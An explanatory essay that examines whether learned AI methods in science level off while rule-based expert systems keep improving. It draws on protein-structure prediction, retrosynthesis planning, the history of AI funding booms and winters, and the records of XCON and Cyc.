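# Do machine-learning methods in science plateau while expert systems keep improving? The evidence from AI's booms and busts

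## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have had two main ways of getting a computer to do skilled work. They can write down what people know and have the computer apply it, or they can let an algorithm adjust a program until its answers fit a large set of examples. According to IEEE Spectrum's 2021 history, *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, supporters of the two approaches long treated them as mutually exclusive and competed for the same money. Both groups have also lived through "AI winters", years in which funding and interest fell after a boom.

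A sceptical reading of this history is roughly that a method that learns from data may succeed spectacularly in one scientific field, but it soon levels off and the success does not spread, while systems built from human expertise keep improving. Parts of this argument come from people who build such systems for a living, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But it combines several claims, and its key terms are ambiguous.

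### Rules, simulators, learned methods and hybrids

An *expert system* is a program that reasons with explicit rules drawn from human specialists. The standard example is MYCIN, which a Stanford team began in the early 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a system into two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, a separate program that applies them. Roughly, one MYCIN rule is that if the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The engine links rules into chains, so given "if A then B" and "if B then C", it can go from A to C. MYCIN mostly worked backward, from the question it had to settle through the rules to something it could ask the physician.

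An expert system improves as specialists revise its rules. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote MYCIN as a student, brought a working version to meetings with the medical specialists, who saw what their rules led to. Because each rule is a more or less separate module, they could change one and quickly see the effect. If the expertise in a field is finite and fairly stable, one would expect this process to produce steady progress.

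A *learned method* gets most of its behaviour from an algorithm that fits it to data. The best-known case in science is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) describes it as a neural network with 93 million adjustable numbers. In training, an algorithm adjusted those numbers until the network's output matched the roughly 170,000 known protein structures. The trained network predicts well, but a biologist cannot read and correct it like a list of rules.

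The difference between learned and hand-built methods is one of degree, hence the word "mostly". A protein, for example, is still the same protein when it is rotated. Jennifer Listgarten, who works on AI and biology at Berkeley, points out in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data* (2023) that a modeller can supply this fact by adding rotated copies of the structures to the training data or by designing the network so that rotation makes no difference. In both cases, Listgarten argues, a person has put the information in.

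A *physics-based simulator* calculates what follows from equations, such as those for the forces between atoms, typically in small time steps. Scientists began simulating protein folding in the 1970s. A simulator is hand-built because people wrote its equations, but it is not an expert system, since its content is physical law rather than a specialist's rules of thumb. *Hand-built method* is the wider term for any method whose main content people wrote in, whether that content is expert rules, physical equations, or a hand-designed search program such as a traditional chess engine.

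In a *hybrid*, both the learned and the hand-built parts are essential. OpenAI's robotic hand, which solved a Rubik's cube, combined neural networks with symbolic AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Scientific cases can be harder to classify. Listgarten mentions using physics simulations to produce training data for a model when real measurements are scarce. The resulting model is a neural network, but much of what it has learned comes from the equations behind the simulations.

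### The claim in four parts

With these terms, the sceptical argument comes apart into four claims:

1. *Levelling off.* After a first success in a scientific field, learned methods soon stop improving.
2. *No carry-over.* Success in one field does not lead to success in others.
3. *Steady improvement.* Hand-built methods keep getting better.
4. *Discounting.* People should therefore discount forecasts of lasting progress from machine learning in science.

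No author appears to have put all four parts of the argument together, and people who hold one part often reject another.

The idea that progress in AI levels off is nearly as old as the field. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a survey for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a recurring pattern of "an early, dramatic success" on easy tasks, followed by "diminishing returns". In machine translation, researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary, then spent about 16 million dollars over ten years without achieving good automatic translation. A much-publicised chess program had not improved in five years. But people had written the content of these programs by hand. One of the few successes that impressed Dreyfus was Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which included a learning program and beat a former Connecticut champion.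 So the oldest version of the complaint is mostly about hand-written programs, the kind of method that is now said to keep improving.

The closest modern statement of the claim comes from chemistry. Chemists plan the synthesis of a complicated molecule backwards, breaking it into simpler and simpler pieces until they reach ones they can buy. Each break corresponds to a known type of reaction. Programs have done this with hand-written reaction rules since Corey and Wipke built the first one in 1969, according to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*. Newer programs use neural networks that learn the reactions from millions of published examples. In *Artificial Intelligence for Retrosynthetic Planning Needs Both Data and Expert Knowledge*, Strieth-Kalthoff, Szymkuć and colleagues (2024) wrote that planners trained only on such examples had "stagnated". These planners coped with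 simple targets but struggled with complex ones, where a route may take tens of steps with about a hundred options at each.

The same paper is the best modern support for steady improvement. Some of its authors had spent a decade writing reaction rules by hand, so they know the work well and have a stake in its value. According to the paper, the number of useful reaction types is no longer growing fast and stands at roughly 50,000 to 100,000, so people can hope to finish listing them. The biggest gain in the authors' own planner came from about 1,000 two-step combinations and 100 conversions between chemical groups that experts picked out. In the narrower job of matching each atom in the starting materials to its place in the product, a simple algorithm with 20 expert rules reached 84% accuracy, against 78% for the best learned tool.

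Even so, these chemists want to combine expert systems with machine learning. They grant that learned planners could in principle catch up with hand-written rules, though they think the necessary data are decades away.

Listgarten is the clearest sceptic about whether success on one scientific problem will carry over to others. She considers protein structure "arguably, the only challenge in biology, or possibly in all the sciences" that DeepMind could have solved, because the problem is easy to define in numbers, enough data already existed in an archive that would cost an estimated 20 billion dollars to replace, and answers could be scored precisely on proteins whose structure was already known. Very few scientific problems meet all three conditions. The machine-learning researcher Daphne Koller gave a related warning about medicines in August 2026. She thinks the next generation of drug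 discovery is short of data by a factor of 1,000, DeepTech深科技 reported in *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒* (2026). *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) is milder, finding that the benefits so far are concentrated in fields with strong data infrastructure and well-coordinated researchers.

Some scientists also discount the claims made for machine learning. Listgarten doubts that the big open questions of science in general "are about to go through phase transitions" through machine learning alone, and the title of The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* shows that the complaint is still current. But Listgarten expects machine learning to advance science at a rate that would be impossible without it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learned methods soon stop improving.

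The opposite view combines the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods given more computing power eventually beat hand-built ones, with the expectation that large models will apply what they learn in data-rich fields to messier ones. Nielsen came round to that expectation in 2023.

### Which methods are supposed to keep improving?

Whether expert systems keep improving depends on what the term "expert systems" covers. In the narrow sense, it means programs like MYCIN, whose rules came from specialists. It can also be used more widely for everything people write by hand, including weather models built from physical equations and chess engines built on search algorithms. The claim could be true in one sense and false in the other. A weather model that gets better every year supports the wide claim but has no bearing on the narrow one, so an argument about programs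 like MYCIN can't rely on examples from physics. Likewise, the collapse of the expert-systems market in the late 1980s is not evidence against simulators.

A system's size is a poor measure of improvement on either reading. IEEE Spectrum reports that Cyc, a project that has been writing common-sense knowledge into a computer since 1984, had reached 24.5 million rules by 2017. That growth reflects steady work, but to show that a system is steadily improving, someone has to give successive versions the same task and find that the later ones make fewer errors.

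In hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with expert rules, it can be hard to tell how much each part contributes. If a planner with expert rules beats one without them, the rules helped, but that doesn't show they would have kept improving on their own. Removing one part and measuring how much performance drops is more informative. The chemists' finding about their 1,000 combinations is roughly this kind of evidence, and it supports the modest claim that a little well-chosen expertise can help more than many additional rules.

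### When is a flat line a plateau?

A *plateau* is a period in which a method's error on a fixed kind of task stops falling although people keep working on it. The task has to be fixed because a flat score may hide progress if the task gets harder from year to year. People have to keep working on it because a flat score is weak evidence about the method if researchers left the field when the money ran out. The definition uses error because raw scores are misleading near the top of a scale.

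Suppose a method's score rises from 90 to 93 out of 100. Its error has fallen by 30%, from 10 points to 7, though the line on a graph looks almost flat. If the method cuts its error by 30% twice more, the score rises to 95.1 and then to about 96.6. The gains are 3 points, 2.1 and 1.5. A method that keeps cutting its error by the same proportion therefore produces a score curve that appears to level off.

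Now suppose that the measurements behind the test are themselves noisy, so that two laboratories measuring the same thing agree only to 93. Then 93 is the *ceiling*, the best score that the task allows. The method has nothing left to gain, and its line will be flat from now on however good it becomes. The useful number is the share of the available gap that an improvement closes:

(new score − old score) / (ceiling − old score)

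An improvement from 90 to 93 closes 30% of the remaining gap if the ceiling is 100, 60% if it is 95, and 100% if it is 93. Judging whether a method has plateaued therefore requires an estimate of the ceiling, which people who claim a plateau often do not give.

Protein structure prediction is a real example. Since 1994, research groups have tested their methods in CASP, a *blind test* held every two years in which they predict structures that experimenters have not yet worked out. A prediction's score is the percentage of the protein's backbone atoms that it places within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Through most of the 2010s the winners typically scored between 30 and 50 in the hardest category. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Even compared with the top of the earlier range, that cut the error by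 about three quarters, from 50 points to 13. No later system can gain as many points, because only 13 are left. Some of those may be out of reach, since even good experimental structures are accurate only to about 1 or 2 ångströms. Nielsen cites a 2022 comparison of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than structures from one of the standard laboratory techniques, and in such cases a more accurate prediction can get a lower score.

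The opposite error is also possible, when scores on a test are near the maximum but the real problem is still unsolved. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) reports that conventional synthesis planners achieve near-complete success on benchmarks drawn from catalogued reactions but falter on many natural products. It also introduces SynthEx, a planner made of cooperating language-model programs, and bears directly on the stagnation that Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues had diagnosed two years earlier. In blinded assessments, expert chemists judged the key steps of SynthEx's routes comparable to those of published human syntheses. The chemists were rating plans, which could still fail in the laboratory. But if the result holds up, the stagnation was a pause in methods that learn from reaction examples, not a limit on learning in general. Language models are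 also trained on a good deal of what chemists have written about why reactions work, which may be part of the expertise missing from the reaction databases.

The choice of cases can also mislead. People notice a method when it makes a sudden jump, and after an unusually large jump the next few years will nearly always look slow. The same would be true of simulators or rule systems chosen this way. A test therefore has to compare learned and hand-built methods on the same task over the same years, and check both for levelling off and steady improvement.

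### What would count as carrying over?

"Carry over" has at least three meanings. In the most demanding sense, a single trained system has to do a new job. IEEE Spectrum used this sense in 2021 when it said that deep-learning systems cannot generalise from one task to another, so that a road-clearing robot cannot make coffee. In a weaker sense, data from one field help in a neighbouring one. Nielsen points out that AlphaFold already benefited from this, since part of its training was to fill in missing amino acids in sequences from genetic databases, which are far larger than the archive of known structures. In the weakest sense, the same general method, trained afresh on new data, works in another science. Listgarten's doubts are mainly about this last sense, and they yield a testable prediction: the method should fail where a field lacks a clear numerical target, enough data or a trustworthy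 score, and should start to work once the field has what it lacked. If that happens, carry-over is limited by the supply of data and good tests, and that limit can change.

The demanding kind of transfer is now in dispute as well. By December 2026, general-purpose language models were beating the best automated methods of the early CASP contests at predicting protein structure, and some commentators were announcing the end of specialised systems. Ouyang objects in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models may have memorised proteins from their training data. This would be *data leakage*, in which information from the test reaches the model during training and inflates its score. The answers to old contest questions are public, so a good score on them is weak evidence of transfer. A good score on a blind test of new proteins would be much stronger evidence.

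Discounting forecasts requires a different kind of evidence. Even if learned methods often level off, a particular forecast is not necessarily too high, because the forecaster may already have allowed for this. The evidence needed is a record of dated forecasts, including sceptical ones, compared with what happened. One sceptical forecast comes from Zhang Zheng, a professor at the University of Hong Kong. In *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), an essay for 知识分子, he recalls arguing from first principles some years ago that AI for science would probably be a small ripple, and says that he was absurdly wrong. He also makes a new sceptical forecast, that automated research will quickly fill the gaps in the existing literature but will not come up with concepts from outside it.

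## How often has AI really gone through boom and bust?

Histories of AI usually describe two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected sixteen published charts of AI's ups and downs, rescaled each to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest, and merged them. The merged chart is a fair record of what people believe about the past. It cannot show whether one boom was bigger than another, because the rescaling gives every chart the same peak and the scores are based on the heights of drawn lines, not on budgets or head counts.

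The episodes behind those lines differ considerably in what people promised, who funded the work and what kind of method fell short. The sceptical argument holds only if the busts followed disappointment with machine-learning methods, and most did not.

### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into readable English. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the computer stored 250 Russian words with their English equivalents and numbered tags assigned by linguists from Georgetown University. In *gyeneral mayor*, the Russian for "major general", *gyeneral* had the tag 21 and *mayor* had the tag 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it searched back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Six rules of this sort covered every sentence in the demonstration.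 Leon Dostert, the Georgetown scholar behind the project, estimated that scientific writing in general might take as many as a hundred. He predicted that electronic translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, perhaps three.

Most of the money for the work that followed came from the Department of Defense. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the sponsors on whether to continue. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that the Department of Defense had spent about $11.9 million over roughly a decade, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million, a total of about $19.8 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimated that closer to $12–13 million reached American translation research, because much of the Air Force's share seems to have gone on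 computer equipment. Dreyfus's 1965 figure of $16 million falls between these two totals.

The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful version. After eight years' work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, which made it slower and more expensive than human translation. In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics documents were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. There was also little shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine output, when human contractors charged $33.

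ALPAC also printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside output from ten years later, and remarked that the older ones read better. This doesn't show that the method got worse, because the task had changed. The 1954 program translated sentences that its designers had picked, while the later programs were given an article on space biology that nobody had prepared them for. Hutchins considers the comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's approach. It is better evidence that sponsors could learn very little about how a program would translate ordinary text from a demonstration with a tiny vocabulary.

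The committee wanted the government to keep supporting basic research on language and computers, and its chairman, John Pierce, suggested $2.5–3 million a year. Instead, its report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, according to Hutchins, although projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. Others, including Georgetown's, had lost their funding before the report. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still working on the problem. So the bust was real, but it affected one application in one country, and the programs that had disappointed the sponsors used hand-written dictionaries and rules.

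### The perceptron, 1958 to 1969

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, by contrast, was an early neural network, built as an electronic machine, that learned from examples. *Between the Booms* (2024), a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a crude 400-pixel camera feeding a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. In training, the machine strengthened or weakened the weights until its outputs fitted the examples. The US Navy paid for the research. In 1958, according to The Conversation, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines that could walk, talk, reproduce and even "be conscious" of their own existence.

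In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron with one layer of weights cannot learn some very simple patterns. The standard example is "exclusive or", for which the machine must switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let each input, x₁ and x₂, be 0 or 1, and let the machine switch on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is a threshold. The machine has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then their sum is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, and the machine also switches on when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No amount of training data gets round this.

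Extra layers of weights between input and output get round this limitation, but researchers need a method for training them. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised one in *Nature* only in 1986.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, like many others, trace the winter of the 1970s to the 1969 critique. Haigh describes a narrower effect. Mainstream AI researchers dropped neural networks so thoroughly that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, but people in engineering and psychology departments kept studying them under names such as pattern recognition. This episode fits the sceptical argument best, because a learned method succeeded early, attracted extravagant promises and then stalled. However, the obstacle was a provable limit of single-layer networks that later networks do not share.

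### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Most accounts blame the first winter on a British report. The country's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divides AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill saw some respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though less than people had hoped. In the bridge category he found a widespread feeling that progress had been "even more disappointing", and doubts about whether there was good reason to do such work. Because this work made AI a single field, his doubts threatened the whole subject. An introduction to the online edition describes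 a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade.

According to Haigh in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's most important AI centre.

In the United States, AI's funding trouble had little to do with its results. Haigh writes that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had reportedly outspent all of AI's other backers worldwide and had given most of the money to MIT and Stanford without formal competitive review. In 1973 Congress, worried since the Vietnam War about the military's influence on universities, barred the agency from funding research that did not directly serve military needs. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions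 to its grants.

Haigh doesn't think all this amounted to a general winter. When Lighthill's report came out, SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Membership grew about 23% a year in what should have been the worst of the winter, compared with about 19% a year in the four years before. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in Google's collection of English-language books during the 1970s.

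Neither measure is direct evidence of funding. Joining a society costs little, and a laboratory could lose half its grants without SIGART losing a member. The group's bulletin later described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Computing as a whole was also expanding. American universities awarded about 15,100 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1980–81, up from 2,400 a decade earlier. Some of SIGART's growth must reflect that expansion, but the ACM's total membership rose by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART was also growing faster than the society as a whole. Word counts are even weaker evidence, because an attack on AI adds to them as much as a discovery does. The count stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

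The better argument for the older account is that a head count gives every researcher equal weight. A few laboratories did much of the field's best-known work and trained the people who taught everyone else. Haigh himself found that the AI textbooks he identified from 1971 to 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford. When ARPA's money for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out, Peter Hart, one of its leading researchers, moved into expert systems. Cuts at these laboratories could set back whole lines of research while membership rose elsewhere. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories probably suffered. But their researchers also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, and he suspects that this made a bad decade for them look like a bad decade for the whole field.

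These positions are compatible. A winter requires a fall in both interest and funding. In the 1970s, funding fell in Britain and at some elite American laboratories, for partly separate reasons, but interest in the field as a whole kept growing. The 1970s therefore don't count as a general winter, which leaves only one.

### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

*How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes how governments did much to inflate the AI boom of the 1980s. Japan had announced its much-publicised Fifth Generation computing project, which aimed partly to let people use computers in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had produced MYCIN, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless Washington invested massively in expert systems. Britain launched the Alvey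 programme and Europe launched ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress direct military uses, including self-driving vehicles. The planners assumed that existing expert systems, language programs and vision programs were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers.

Private money followed, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985. Companies such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp sold "shells", which were inference engines without rules, and customers added rules from their own expertise. Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated sold workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. The industry's favourite advertisement was XCON, a rule-based program that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers.

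Makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun and Apollo, had far more customers than the Lisp machine companies, and their computers soon overtook the specialised ones at much lower cost. The shell companies sold the cheap part of an expert system. Most of the expense was in getting knowledge from specialists and turning it into rules, so customers wanted systems that already contained that knowledge. Customers who built their own systems found that they had to hire new experts to maintain programs meant to replace scarce experts. None of the four shell companies that Senator names exists today.

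The systems themselves also disappointed people because they gave unreliable answers near the edge of their knowledge and could not learn when circumstances changed. Even a good one might save little, since diagnosis, as Senator points out, is only a small part of a doctor's job. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its flagship autonomous land vehicle, and its leaders turned to high-performance numerical computing instead. Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed.

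This time the measures agree. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, but other writers say the winter ended in the mid-1990s.

Word counts probably exaggerate the bust. Companies kept using rule-based software but renamed it "business logic", and many neural-network researchers preferred to call their subject machine learning. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Still, a change of vocabulary cannot fully explain the bust, because conference attendance, company sales and DARPA's priorities all moved the same way.

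The largest bust in AI's history followed a boom in expert systems, the method that is supposed to improve steadily. This removes the main historical precedent for the claim that learned methods surge and then decline, because investors in the 1980s were not backing machine learning. The leading textbooks of the time barely mentioned neural networks. The bust doesn't prove that expert systems had reached a technical limit, since a company can go bankrupt while its technology is still improving.

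### Funding and technical progress

A funding winter and a plateau are easy to confuse because both appear on a chart as a dip or a flat stretch. The consulting firm Gartner popularised the hype cycle, a curve in which a new technology climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough and then recovers slowly. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain this curve as the sum of a bell-shaped curve for expectations and an S-shaped curve for what the technology can do. The S-shaped curve rises throughout, first slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The trough appears because expectations collapse faster than the technology improves. The hype cycle is only a sketch, but it shows how a method can be improving fastest while its reputation is falling.

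AI made considerable progress during the winter that began after 1987. Statistical methods took over much of language processing in those years, and in 1996 a Bell Labs neural network that read handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-reading machines. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. Strategic Computing, by contrast, had generous funding, but most of its projects outside speech recognition, which went well, were disappointing.

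Funding affects progress, which makes some of these episodes impossible to interpret. Few American groups had the funds to work on rule-based translation after 1966, so its lack of progress there over the next decade is poor evidence of how good it could have become.

AI is also a collection of techniques that rise and fall separately. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point to a research boom between 2000 and 2010 in the Semantic Web, a plan to label the contents of the web so that programs could reason about them logically. This boom came in the middle of the period that the published charts mark as winter, and none of the charts shows it. Like the expert-systems boom, it relied on explicitly written knowledge and eventually faded.

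### The present boom

The current boom, in learned methods, is far larger. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, according to the Stanford figures that Senator cites. That is about 250 times his estimate for 1985, or more than 80 times after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough, because the later figure covers all of AI and the earlier one mainly expert systems. In June 2024 Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that AI models run on, became the most valuable company in the world, as Haigh noted in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025). Research has shifted just as quickly. The number of papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. The boom was still under way at the end of 2026.

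Senator sees several similarities between today's AI and that of the 1980s. A single technique dominates both research and commerce, it needs special hardware, and excitement has outpaced careful analysis of what it is good for. Expert systems and language models also both capture human knowledge, though language models absorb it from what people have written on the internet. According to figures he cites, 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function, yet 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing.

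The differences are at least as important as the similarities. In the 1980s manufacturers made AI hardware in small quantities, mainly for research laboratories. Today some of the world's richest companies make it and have built it into ordinary computing infrastructure. A language model's knowledge is also broad and easy to acquire, though nobody has checked it all and people can't read it from the network's weights. The difficulty of acquiring knowledge by hand was the biggest single problem for expert systems, so the comparison is weakest there. It is stronger on reliability and on the danger of automating only a small part of someone's job.

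Senator describes three things that can happen to a field when enthusiasm runs out, deliberately leaving aside whether language models can reason or will overcome their technical faults. In "disillusionment", funding disappears and researchers avoid the name AI, as happened after expert systems. In "realism", the boom fades slowly and the technique becomes one tool among many; he hopes for this and thinks it the most likely. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds its promises and transforms the world. His example is the internet, which did so only after the hype of the late 1990s had collapsed. A crash in AI investment would therefore not, by itself, show that the models had stopped improving.

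## Which expert systems kept improving after the 1980s?

Some expert systems outlived the companies that sold them, and a few are still in use. Hardly any have a record of errors falling year after year on the same task. For most, the surviving evidence is a count of rules, one good test or a savings figure from the owner.

### XCON made fewer errors but needed more upkeep

XCON, the program that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), has one of the better records. DEC let customers choose the parts of a VAX computer almost freely, so most orders were unique. A typical order had about 90 components, and someone had to spot missing parts and work out where everything went. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for this job. McDermott describes in *The Formative Years* (1981) how he built a rule-based one at Carnegie Mellon University.

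Each rule in XCON has a list of conditions and an action. For example, one rule applies when the program is placing modules, the next module is a certain type of terminal interface, and a suitable rack has enough free slots. Its action is to start checking for panel space. At every step the inference engine compares the rules with a description of the order so far, and if several match, it uses the most specific one. The job can be done in a sequence that never requires undoing a step, so the program needs very little trial and error.

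McDermott's prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. That autumn six experts checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using the program in January 1980. A rewrite in the following months cut it to about 500 rules, close to the 480 reported in Communications of the ACM for the first release. By December it had 850.

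Real orders were harder than the test had suggested. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five groups, two of which were wrong rules and missing rules, so the rules were at fault in roughly 16% of orders. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders and reached 95–98% accuracy. The two measures are not quite the same, but errors must have fallen considerably, even as the program began configuring more types of computer. XCON's improvement over those six years fits the sceptical argument that expert systems keep improving.

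Keeping XCON accurate took more and more work. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that the system had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is around 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was designing a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems.

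DEC could afford this. It said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, and even the Middlesex notes' lower figure of $25 million for XCON would have paid for a large team. Few other companies had a problem so expensive and so well suited to rules. Much of the maintenance produced no lasting improvement, because new products kept making old rules obsolete. DEC declined in the 1990s, Compaq bought it in 1998, and thousands of carefully checked rules about VAX components lost their value.

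### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book by the MYCIN team, calls getting knowledge out of specialists and into rules "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". Specialists can't simply list what they know, but they are much better at explaining what is wrong with an incorrect answer. A programmer known as a knowledge engineer therefore shows them case after case and turns their objections into rules. McDermott's experts wrongly swore that they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the job.

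The MYCIN team tried to save labour in several ways. Tools that let specialists edit the rules directly worked for simple subjects, but complex ones still required knowledge engineers, partly because the specialists seemed to have less time to spare as the subject got harder. The team also considered having a program read medical journals, but rewriting the articles in language simple enough for the program looked like as much work as writing the rules. The team had no tool for reaching agreement when specialists thought about a disease in different terms, and the best solution it found was to put one person in charge of the whole rule base.

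Part of the difficulty is the kind of knowledge these systems contain. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that expert systems mostly rely on ready-made tactics, because programs that reasoned from first principles were too slow for large practical problems. A physician can use physiology to reason about an unusual case, but a program without that knowledge can handle the exception only if someone has already written it in.

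New rules also affect old ones. One rule's conclusion may be another's condition, or two rules may apply to the same situation and recommend different actions. With n rules there are

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs that could interact in this way. XCON's 480 rules made about 115,000 pairs, and its 6,200 rules made about 19 million. The number of rules grew 13-fold and the number of pairs about 167-fold. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, and McDermott grouped his rules by subtask to keep it that way. But whoever changes a rule has to know which others it touches. Even at 750 rules he found duplicates, and clusters of special rules where one general rule would have done. Clearing these up and simplifying the program's methods removed about 150 rules, and he expected that it would need rewriting again.

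A well-chosen generalisation can prevent much of this growth. The best examples come from Cyc, the most determined attempt to overcome the bottleneck by sheer effort.

### Forty years of Cyc

Doug Lenat, who began Cyc in 1984, thought expert systems failed outside their speciality because they lacked common sense. Lenat (1995) described Cyc as an expert system for all everyday objects and actions. It contained facts that nobody bothers to publish, such as that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, he expected the program to learn the rest by reading and running its own scientific experiments, according to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

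Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how Cyc's staff found this knowledge. The staff took a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked how a reader knows whose head it is. The reader knows that horses have heads and barns do not. The staff generalized this as far as they could, to "animals have heads", and wrote it in formal logic. Stating separately that a moose is not a mouse, a mouse is not an oak, and so on would take on the order of 100 million rules for the 10,000 most common types of living things. The staff instead gave Cyc the biological classification of species and a single rule that two groups are separate unless one belongs to the other.

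Cyc then ran into a speed problem, because a logic rich enough to express ordinary sentences makes reasoning extremely slow. Even one step from tens of millions of statements can produce tens of billions of new ones. Lenat's team added specialised shortcuts, such as ones for solving quadratic equations and balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff often showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such a long route, and wrote another shortcut, so people were now writing much of the reasoning by hand as well as the knowledge. The general theorem prover, which was supposed to handle everything else, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so Lenat quietly switched it off in about 2013.

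By 2023 Cyc had used about 2,000 person-years, as Lenat had estimated. Adding staff had not helped, since larger teams generally got less done in total. Cyc had about 30 million rules but still could not teach itself. Liu, in *Cyc*, concludes that the project failed and may never reach maturity, and puts the cost at $200 million. Cycorp, the company that owns Cyc, says the first decade alone cost $100 million. Haigh's figure of more than $500 million probably covers the whole research consortium where Cyc began.

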